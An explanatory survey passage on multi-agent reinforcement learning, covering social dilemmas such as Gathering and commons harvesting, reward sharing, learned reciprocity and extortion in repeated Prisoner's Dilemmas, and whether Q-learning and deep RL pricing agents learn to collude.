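In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents to play a simple fighting game that is too large for exact calculation. They used two versions of PPO, EMAgnet, and a method that practises mainly against past opponents it tends to lose to. All the agents won roughly 85 to 95 per cent of games against random play, but rarely won against challengers trained to beat them. EMAgnet beat both versions of PPO on average. Its challengers earned higher returns than those trained against the other methods, but the difference in exploitability between EMAgnet and PPO was not statistically significant.

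The game also has a special attack that requires holding a button for 15 consecutive steps, followed by the right direction. An agent acting at random has about a 0.001 per cent chance of doing this. Almost none of the agents learned the attack, and one version of PPO learned it briefly and then lost it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a stronger entropy bonus could make such moves even harder to learn, although it reduces exploitability in small games. They tuned their algorithms only roughly, so better settings might produce agents that are harder to beat.

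## Conflict and cooperation over shared resources

Exploitability is a suitable measure for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed setting, however, all the agents can do badly even when each is playing a best response to the others, which researchers call a social dilemma. For example, fishing boats that share a lake can overfish it because a boat that holds back alone only leaves more fish for the others.

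*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared team reward. However, mixed games have many poor equilibria, and experiments with independent DQN and PPO agents show how learners end up in them. The experiments also show that agents sometimes preserve a shared resource by driving each other away from it.

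### Greed, fear and the four payoffs

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe the game:

- $R$ (reward) goes to each player if both cooperate.
- $P$ (punishment) goes to each player if both defect.
- $S$ (sucker) goes to a player that cooperates while the other defects.
- $T$ (temptation) goes to a player that defects while the other cooperates.

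Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a standard set of conditions for a dilemma:

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,\qquad\text{and}\qquad T>R\ \text{ or }\ P>S$$

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better than both mutual defection and being exploited. The third ensures that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives players a motive to defect. If $T>R$, the motive is greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. If $P>S$, the motive is fear, because defecting protects a player from a partner that defects.

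Three classic games combine these motives differently:

| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed ($T-R$) | Fear ($P-S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields a higher reward whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, it does so only if the other player also defects, so two hunters who both prefer deer may settle for hares. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome is that neither does. Deep learners can resolve conflicts like Chicken unequally. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) reports that two deep Q-networks learned to avoid collisions but did not share the burden of avoidance equally, even though their starting positions were symmetric.

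### From single actions to whole policies

A fishing boat has no button marked "cooperate". Its crew cooperates or defects through many decisions about where to go and how much to catch. Leibo and colleagues therefore applied the labels to policies instead of actions. In their definition, a sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones. If $\pi^C$ and $\pi^D$ are policies from the two sets, the payoffs are player 1's expected returns from some starting state:

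$$R=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^C},\quad S=V_1^{\pi^C,\pi^D},\quad T=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^C},\quad P=V_1^{\pi^D,\pi^D}$$

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these returns satisfy the inequalities above. Since cooperation is usually a matter of degree, the researcher has to choose a behaviour metric and two thresholds. If the metric is how often a policy attacks, for example, policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper threshold count as defecting, and those in between get no label.

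To estimate the four payoffs, researchers build an empirical payoff matrix:

1. They train agents under different conditions, some likely to encourage cooperation and others likely to discourage it.
2. They sort the resulting policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. They play cooperators and defectors against each other in all four combinations, in the version of the game they want to classify.
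4. They average the returns for each combination and repeat the matches until the averages settle.

Suppose the result for an apple-collecting game is the following matrix. The numbers are invented, and agent 1's return comes first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 60, 60 | 20, 75 |
| Agent 1 defects | 75, 20 | 35, 35 |

Here $R=60$, $S=20$, $T=75$ and $P=35$. The first three conditions hold, since 60 is greater than both 35 and 20, and 120 is greater than 95. Greed and fear are both 15, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If exploiting a cooperator earned 55 instead of 75, greed would be −5 and the game would be a Stag Hunt. If mutual defection earned 15 instead of 35, fear would be −5 and the game would be Chicken.

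A difference of five apples can therefore change the classification. If each average had a standard error of 4, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 5.7, so a five-apple difference could easily be due to chance. The matrix also includes only policies from the two sets. An equilibrium of the matrix need not be an equilibrium of the full game, because some third policy might do better than both.

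### Tagging rivals and hunting together

Leibo and colleagues applied this method to two games, each with two independent DQN agents. In Gathering, the agents move around a grid and receive 1 point for each apple they collect, and each apple reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam ahead of them. An agent hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a set number of steps. Tagging gives no reward to the agent that fires and no direct penalty to the agent it hits.

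The researchers varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a tagged player stayed out of the game. They trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, and measured how often each agent fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagging removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted.

A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose $f$ apples appear per step, the agents share them equally, and neither can collect more than $m$ per step. If an agent spends $k$ steps tagging its rival and then has $N$ steps alone, its net gain in apples is

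$$N\left[\min(m,f)-\min(m,f/2)\right]-k\min(m,f/2)$$

If an agent can collect at most $m=0.2$ apples per step and takes $k=10$ steps to tag its rival, the benefit of tagging depends on how scarce apples are and how long the rival is gone. When apples are scarce ($f=0.1$ new apples per step), the agent gains 0.75 apples overall if the rival is gone for 25 steps, but loses 0.25 if the rival returns after 5. When apples are abundant ($f=0.4$), both agents can already collect at the maximum rate, so the tagger gains nothing from removing its rival and loses the 2 apples it could have collected while tagging.

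Leibo and colleagues built the payoff matrix from cooperators trained where apples were abundant and removals short, and defectors trained where apples were scarce and removals long. Most settings that met the conditions for a dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed was present because an agent could gain by removing a peaceful rival. Fear was also present because a cooperator facing a defector got no time alone, while two defectors tended to tag each other alternately, which gave each some. However, because the cooperators had trained with plentiful apples, some of their losses could reflect poor skills for scarce conditions rather than restraint.

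In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward, and a joint capture is worth more than a lone one. Leibo and colleagues found that the average number of wolves present at each capture rose with the bonus for joint captures and with the capture radius. A larger radius would include both wolves more often even if they moved in the same way, so the effect of the bonus is better evidence of a change in behaviour.

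The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they found each other first and then hunted together. Other times, one wolf found the prey and waited nearby for its partner. The empirical payoff matrices for different settings included all three classic social dilemmas.

### Why a larger network had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues also varied the learning algorithm while keeping the games the same:

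| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More tagging | More lone captures |
| Larger replay buffer | Less tagging | Fewer lone captures |
| Larger network | More tagging | Fewer lone captures |

An agent that discounts the future less has more reason to tag, because firing takes time now and gains apples later. An apple 25 steps away counts for 78 per cent of its value at $\gamma=0.99$ but only 7 per cent at $\gamma=0.9$. When apples were very plentiful, even the more patient agents did not learn to tag. This reasoning is harder to apply to Wolfpack, where patience ought to make a wolf more willing to wait for its partner.

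The larger buffer held a million transitions instead of 100,000, or about a thousand episodes instead of a hundred. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the extra experience helped agents learn to dodge the beam more than it helped them learn to aim it, and that it helped wolves learn to coordinate. But a larger buffer also holds older data about the other agent, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this from the effect of having more data.

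Agents with larger networks defected more in the apple-collecting game and cooperated more in Wolfpack because they were better able to learn the more complicated behaviour in each. An agent that only collects apples can almost ignore its rival, while one that tags its rival has to track and aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while a cooperative one has to take its partner's position into account.

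Two games can both produce a Prisoner's Dilemma payoff matrix and still respond in opposite ways to a change in the agents, because the matrix shows what each policy earns but not how hard it is to learn. This is the strongest argument for studying policies instead of matrices. However, the explanation based on learning difficulty was proposed after the result was known. Researchers could test it by adding an action that automatically hits the nearest rival. If the difficulty of aiming explains the result, small and large networks should then tag about equally often.

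*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own summary (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), concluded that greater capacity can lead to more or less cooperation depending on the situation, and gave results of both kinds. The Gathering result alone could suggest that more capable agents are more hostile. Quartz's *Google's AI got "highly aggressive" when competition got stressful* reported that more intelligent networks were quicker to become aggressive when aggression was advantageous. It also reported 40 million rounds of the game, but the research paper had 40 million steps.

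### Aggression or foraging

Leibo and colleagues called their measure of beam use "aggressiveness", but foraging explains the results at least as well. Tagging a rival gave no reward by itself, and agents did it less when removing the rival would not bring them more apples. An agent that was aggressive in a stronger sense would presumably keep firing in those cases. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes tagging as a way for an agent to get time alone with scarce apples.

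Counting shots does not reveal why an agent fires. An untrained agent chooses at random among eight actions and so fires on 12.5 per cent of steps. At the end of training, a tenth of its actions were still random, so exploration alone would make it fire on 1.25 per cent of steps. A more informative measure would be whether agents fire mainly when a rival is close to an apple that they could reach themselves.

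Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, argued that the experiment showed "nothing at all", because agents that can fire a laser in a game will fire it when that helps them win. This is a fair objection to describing the agents as hostile. But the laser explains only why tagging was possible, not how tagging varied with scarcity or why network size had opposite effects in the two games. Whether tagging counts as emergent is a separate question.

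### A commons that the agents can destroy

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, agents could destroy the supply. An apple's chance of growing back depended on how many others remained within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
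|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| More than 4 | 0.10 | 10 steps |

Each agent learned from its own rewards with its own DQN. An agent that took the last apple in an area got one point, but then no agent could get any more apples from that area until the next episode. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, and a single hit removed an agent for 25 steps.

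Because individual returns say little about the state of such a group, Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures. For $N$ agents with returns $R^i$ in an episode of $T$ steps, they are:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples collected per step, $\sum_i R^i/T$.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}$$

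- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, or $N$ minus the average number in time-out.

Among twelve agents, equality is 1 when all collect equal amounts and $1/12$, or about 0.08, when one collects everything. In a 1,000-step episode, sustainability is about 500 if the agents harvest steadily throughout, but about 100 if they harvest steadily and strip the map within the first 200 steps. Peace is 9 if each of the twelve agents spends a quarter of its time out of the game.

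A single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently without exhausting the apples. Groups went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues called naivety, tragedy and maturity. In the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, agents wandered and collected apples as they came across them. They quickly stopped tagging because it brought them no benefit. The apples remained plentiful because the agents were bad at finding them.

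As all the agents got better at harvesting, they began to exhaust the supply, which left every one of them worse off. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through an episode, and they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

After about 1,500 episodes, agents discovered that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for them, and they gradually began to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, but efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at once. When the researchers disabled tagging, the final policies were much less sustainable, so the agents had not learned restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work on this kind of game as showing that sustainability came from excluding competitors.

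Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found independent support for the explanation based on group size. They trained separate PPO agents in Commons Harvest, a similar game from the Melting Pot suite, starting with one player and gradually adding more. With two to four players, all five training runs maintained good harvests, but with five to seven, performance collapsed. An agent keeps the whole reward for an apple but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its share of the loss shrinks as the group grows.

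Tagging could also create private territory. When Perolat and colleagues allowed only one of twelve agents to tag, it guarded a small part of the map, kept the apples there growing and collected more than the others, who generally exhausted the apples elsewhere. When all twelve could tag, inequality was greater on maps whose regions had a single entrance than on maps with more entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Its lead eventually disappeared on one map but persisted on another where one region was more productive.

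Tagging was defection in Gathering, but in the commons it helped the whole group recover from the tragedy. The agents still tagged too much, as shown by a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return of each type of policy against the number of players of one type. After 3,000 episodes, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag, but the group's total return was highest when seven players did not tag.

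Crowding can also help agents explore. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) divided agents among simulated islands and increased a species' population wherever its returns were high. All members of a species shared one network. In one game, clams could settle immediately, for a modest reward, or first swim more than ten steps to a richer site. Agents that trained alone settled immediately, and an added reward for curiosity did not reliably change this. On crowded islands, clams whose shells touched earned nothing, so they spread out, found the richer sites, and kept using them when tested alone. Training with a fixed population of 32 worked less consistently. In another game, populations of four species earned more than populations of one species, because different species could specialise in different plants. The method adds a rule for moving agents between islands,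 so these results do not show what ordinary independent learners would do.

### How the labels affect the result

Researchers still disagree about which motive drives overharvesting. Willis and colleagues found that agents in Commons Harvest got more reward by defecting, however many others cooperated. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, tested independent PPO in three versions of the game and found fear but not greed. An agent got more reward by defecting if some others defected, but more by cooperating if everyone else cooperated. With fear alone, agents that all cooperated would have no reason to switch to the defecting policies in the test.

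The choice of policies may explain some of the disagreement. Both teams used agents trained on individual rewards as defectors. For cooperators, Guo and colleagues used agents trained on a common reward, while Willis and colleagues used agents that kept more of their own rewards. The maps and training methods also differed, so finding the cause would require swapping policies between the two set-ups.

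Poor collective results do not prove that a game is a social dilemma. In Externality Mushrooms, red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a reward that all agents share. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. PPO agents trained directly in the full group ate red ones almost exclusively. Willis and colleagues found that agents would have earned more for themselves by eating green ones, because their partners would later eat the extra green mushrooms too. The game therefore did not meet the definition of a dilemma, and the agents' apparent selfishness was a failure to learn about a delayed benefit. Agents did learn to value green mushrooms when the researchers added players one at a time.

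Researchers can prompt language models to act as cooperators or defectors, which avoids having to choose thresholds for telling the two apart. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) does this with five copies of a language model, and both of its environments meet the conditions for a social dilemma. This method shows what happens when agents follow assigned roles, but not which roles they would learn.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that language models are poor subjects for such studies because they learned to predict text and have nothing at stake in the outcome. They ran 540 agents in groups of four that drew on a supposedly shared stock. In one condition, agents had to withdraw enough to survive, and 22 to 32 per cent failed to, depending on the model. None of the 540 always took the maximum.

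However, as Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the environment granted every request in full, so no agent's choice affected another. The four payoffs therefore satisfy $R=S$ and $T=P$, which rules out a dilemma. The agents may have followed the story of a shared resource rather than the actual rules, but the experiment cannot show whether they would exploit each other.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports a result closer to Gathering. Its agents independently decide whether to use a resource whose limited capacity they do not know. When the resource was scarce, both reinforcement learning and a mixture of different language models made overload more likely, although forming groups reduced the risk.

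### Shared rewards and costly punishment

If agents overharvest because others bear most of the cost, giving each agent a share of the others' rewards should help. Willis and colleagues let each of $n$ agents keep a fraction $s$ of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

$$R_i'=sR_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j$$

With seven agents in Commons Harvest, the group harvested an average of 295 apples at $s=0.33$ and 540 at $s=0.29$. At $s=0.29$, an agent gets 40 per cent as much reward from another agent's apple as from its own. The agents had learned to overharvest before they began exchanging rewards, so the change in rewards was enough to get them out of a poor equilibrium.

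Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with different amounts of sharing. The columns show how much another agent's reward counts relative to an agent's own, from nothing to full value, and the entries are average group returns:

| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

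On the open Harvest map, agents with individual rewards left an average of about one apple, compared with 24 under a common reward. Full sharing gave the best result on this map, although a sharing value of 0.4 had been enough in the experiment by Willis and colleagues. Partial sharing worked best in Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river, but results varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that a fully common reward brings back the credit assignment problem.

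Punishment is harder for independent learners to use. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave agents an action that reduced another agent's reward and their own by the same amount. Independent actor-critic agents with this option often still failed to cooperate. In the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 point for taking a coin of its partner's colour and the partner loses 2, they kept taking each other's coins.

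The difference from tagging probably lies in who benefits and when. An agent that tags a rival in the commons can collect extra apples within the next 25 steps, whereas an agent that imposes a fine loses reward immediately and gains only if the other agent later changes its policy, which may take many updates. Tang and colleagues obtained cooperation by adding a network that predicts which actions by others are harmful, and a rule that sets the fine and stops the punishment when it has no effect. In the Coin Game, the group's average reward was 24.6 with this method and 0.01 without the prediction network.

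## Defection, cooperation and collusion in repeated games

In a repeated game, the same agents play a matrix game many times, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Selfish players can sustain cooperation by rewarding it and punishing defection. Independent learners usually fail to discover this strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and end up defecting. In simulated markets, however, pairs of learning sellers often settle on high prices, which amounts to cooperation at the buyers' expense. Economists disagree about whether these sellers have learned to punish price cuts or have not finished learning.

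### The pull towards defection

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability $p$ and its partner with probability $q$. With the four payoffs $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ of a social dilemma, the agent's expected reward in a single round is

$$V=pqR+p(1-q)S+(1-p)qT+(1-p)(1-q)P$$

A policy-gradient learner changes $p$ in the direction that raises $V$:

$$\frac{dV}{dp}=q(R-T)+(1-q)(S-P)$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, this gradient is $-q-(1-q)=-1$. The agent therefore learns to cooperate less, and at the same rate however often its partner cooperates. If a network outputs the log-odds of cooperating instead of the probability, the gradient becomes $-p(1-p)$. Learning then slows as $p$ approaches zero, but it never changes direction.

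In the Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, the gradient is $2q-1$. An agent moves towards hunting deer if its partner does so more than half the time, and towards hares otherwise. When both learn in very small steps, the sum of their probabilities changes as

$$\frac{d(p+q)}{dt}=2(p+q-1)$$

so the starting point decides the outcome. Agents that start at 0.7 and 0.4 both end up hunting deer, although the second one mostly hunted hares at first. Agents that start at 0.6 and 0.3 both end up with hares. Two untrained networks that choose each action about half the time start almost exactly on the dividing line, and chance can push them either way.

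### Why memory is not enough

The best-known strategy for sustaining cooperation is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat in this Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects once gains 1 point immediately but loses 3 points in the next round if it then returns to cooperating. Cooperation therefore gives a higher discounted return than defection if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above one third.

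An agent needs some record of the past to play this way. A policy that remembers only the previous round consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. In games played from images, the current frame may not show what the partner did earlier. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation in such games. They also note that mutual defection remains an equilibrium when memory is added, so learners may still end up defecting.

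A short calculation shows why they usually do. Let $d$ be the difference between the partner's probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates and after it defects. If the agent's own later moves don't depend on the past, cooperating costs it 1 point now and brings an expected $3d$ points in the next round. It pays only if

$$3\gamma d>1$$

With $\gamma=0.96$, cooperation is the better choice only if the partner is at least 35 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Reciprocity is therefore worth learning only with a partner that already reciprocates. An untrained network hardly responds to the last move, so this difference, $d$, is close to zero and both agents learn to defect. Once they defect almost all the time, they rarely observe the results of cooperating.

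### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, confirmed that independent policy-gradient learners that remember only the previous round learn to defect. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of −1 per round and mutual defection gave −2. The independent learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs, whether they followed exact gradients or estimated them from play, so noisy estimates did not cause the defection.

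Their alternative, LOLA, gives each agent a prediction of how its partner will learn. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two agents' policy parameters. Agent 1 maximises its return after an expected learning step by agent 2:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the partner's step. Since $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, agent 1 can choose its policy partly for its effect on what agent 2 learns. This would achieve nothing in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma above, where the partner's gradient is −1 whatever agent 1 does. With memory, agent 1 can make cooperation profitable for its partner by reciprocating.

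Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with estimated ones. In the Coin Game, where taking a coin of the partner's colour hurts the partner, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour, while independent learners took coins indiscriminately. The share fell to about 60 per cent when LOLA agents had to infer their partner's parameters from its behaviour instead of reading them directly. *COLA* (2022) also criticises LOLA for assuming that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet.

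Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into the agent instead. They first trained two policies by self-play, a selfish one in which each agent maximised its own reward and a cooperative one in which both maximised the sum. During a game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and estimates how much its partner gains by departing from cooperation:

$$D_t=Q_2(s_t,a_2)-Q_2(s_t,\pi_2^C(s_t))$$

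Here $Q_2$ is the partner's expected return under cooperative play, $a_2$ is the partner's actual move and $\pi_2^C(s_t)$ is the cooperative move. When the running total of these gains passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. In the 3, 0, 4, 1 game, compared with mutual cooperation, the partner gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in a round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment would be enough.

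Because the agent judges the value of its partner's actions rather than the exact actions, it does not punish harmless differences, such as taking a different route to the same coin. The selfish half of the method is ordinary independent learning, but the designers supply the rule for switching, so the resulting cooperation is weak evidence of what the underlying algorithm would discover on its own.

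### Cooperation from a varied pool of opponents

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026) got agents trained with a standard algorithm to cooperate by changing their training partners. The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scored 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 2 and its partner −1. The agents were recurrent networks that took in the whole history of the game.

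Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed opponents with five randomly drawn probabilities. It had no information about which kind of opponent it faced. Some learners were independent learners using A2C, a close relative of PPO. Others used a new method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict the course of the game and chooses actions by simulating 15 rounds ahead.

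Both kinds learned to cooperate with each other. They probably did not just pick up a habit of cooperating from the fixed opponents, because defecting would have earned more against most of them. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more than defecting only if it makes the opponent at least about 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. If a random opponent's response depended only on the learner's last move, just one in eight such opponents would meet that condition.

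Weis and colleagues explain the result through extortion, which means cooperating just often enough that the other player's best response is to cooperate fully. Suppose an extortionist cooperates 60 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns $0.6\times1+0.4\times(-1)=0.2$ per round, more than the zero it would get by always defecting. The extortionist earns $0.6\times1+0.4\times2=1.4$.

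They tested the explanation in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed opponents. It learned to work out within a game what kind of opponent it had and to switch to the best response, without any change to the network's weights.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the frozen agent's readiness to adapt and took the larger share of the reward.
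3. They trained two of these extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then, as the weights changed, from one game to the next.

In the mixed pool, a learner has to stay adaptable to do well against the fixed opponents, and this adaptability gives other learners a reason to reward its cooperation.

Two changes to the training led to mutual defection. The first removed the fixed opponents. For PPI, this also involved different pretraining data, so the A2C result is better evidence of the effect of removing the fixed opponents. The second change kept them but told the learner at the start who its opponent was, so it no longer needed to infer this from the opponent's moves. This result is more informative because the learners met the same variety of opponents and still defected. Variety apparently helps cooperation only if it forces agents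 to adapt during the game.

A2C was less reliable than PPI in the staged experiment. Its extortionists at first moved towards cooperation with each other, but some later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. The A2C agent that exploited a frozen opponent also behaved irregularly, which suggests that it had found a weakness specific to that opponent rather than a general strategy of extortion.

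The experiment used small networks and covered one game with two actions. The game's fixed length is another limitation, because defecting is always the better choice in the last round, and an agent that expects this has no reason to cooperate in the round before. Weis and colleagues judged 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to act as if the game had no end, but a more capable learner might count the rounds.

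### Q-learning sellers and high prices

Two firms that sell similar products face much the same problem as two prisoners. Both earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had Q-learning algorithms set the prices. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, its sales are

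$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

and with a cost of 1 per unit, its profit is $(p_i-1)q_i$. The final 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, which gives each firm a profit of 0.223. The monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is about 1.93 and gives each firm 0.337.

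If the firms could choose only between these two prices, the payoffs would form a Prisoner's Dilemma, with $R=0.337$, $S=0.118$, $T=0.368$ and $P=0.223$. A learner that ignored the past would therefore have the same incentive to choose the low price as it has to defect in the matrix game.

Each algorithm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its table had $15^2\times15=3{,}375$ entries. It began by choosing at random and explored less and less over time. To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues calculated how far profits had risen from the equilibrium level towards the monopoly level. With two firms, this profit gain is

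$$\frac{\text{average profit per firm}-0.223}{0.337-0.223}$$

A value of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means full monopoly profits.

They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent in every combination. At the settings they examined most closely, it was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. But learning was slow. With rates in the middle of the range, it took 850,000 periods on average, or about 97 years if prices changed hourly.

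As economists use the word, collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable, so high prices alone don't show that the algorithms had learned to collude. To look for such a scheme, the researchers let the algorithms settle, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies.

The other firm responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm that made the forced cut earned lower discounted profits than if it had left its price alone. When the cut was small, both firms then charged even less than the cut price before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

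The algorithms also priced much more competitively when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the price grid, since the grid price just above the equilibrium price gives a gain of about 12 per cent.

### What deep learners do in the same market

Results with neural networks vary widely. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cites work by Hettich in which DQN reached high prices faster than tabular Q-learning in this market. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite of a collusive DQN. They tested three algorithms in the same market and in two others where buyers all choose the cheaper seller, with 20 runs each. The approximate profit gains were:

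| Market | Tabular Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano's market | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cheaper seller gets all buyers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The same, with limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

DQN's profit gain of 0.1 in the first market is no larger than the price grid alone could produce, and the same may be true of its gain in the second. If the 15 prices are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, both firms charging the lowest price above zero is an equilibrium of a single round, with a profit gain of 0.27. In the second market, where capacity is limited, undercutting brings fewer extra customers, and there is an equilibrium one price step higher with a gain of 0.49. Profits in that market are therefore weak evidence of collusion for any of the three algorithms.

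Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN's replay buffer disrupts collusion by mixing up the order of events, and that PPO's small updates keep it from settling on high prices. They did not test these explanations separately. The deep learners trained for 100,000 steps and the tabular learners for a million, so the comparison doesn't show what DQN and PPO would do with equally long training.

Frick used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer and keeps its policy random enough to continue exploring. The sellers could charge any price within a range. After 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices change hourly, the average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30 per cent, well above the competitive level but below the 40 per cent that firms would gain by choosing prices uniformly at random.

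Frick also forced price cuts, and 36 per cent of them were unprofitable. The other firm typically punished these cuts for one period, and prices then rose gradually. The remaining cuts were profitable, but usually by only a few hundredths of a per cent or less. The 36 per cent figure is hard to interpret as progress towards collusion, because the share of unprofitable cuts was 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A firm that already charges nearly the best price for a single round has little to gain from a cut, whether or not its rival would punish it.

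In a footnote, Frick reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80 per cent within about 5,000 periods, whereas Deng and colleagues found gains near zero. Frick's PPO sellers charged high prices regardless of what the other firm did. This cannot be an equilibrium, since either firm could undercut the other without being punished. Frick's sellers may have stopped partway through learning, while Deng's, which trained 20 times as long, may have learned to undercut. Differences in implementation could also explain the results. Running both versions for the same length of time would help to show which explanation is right.

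### Learned punishment or incomplete learning

Some high prices do not depend on punishment. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) examines work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learners charged high prices without any memory, so they could not have been responding to earlier price cuts. Those learners explored through optimistic initialisation, in which every action starts with an unrealistically high estimated value and the algorithm tries actions until their estimates fall. When Calvano and colleagues replaced this with random exploration, prices dropped to the lowest allowed price above cost.

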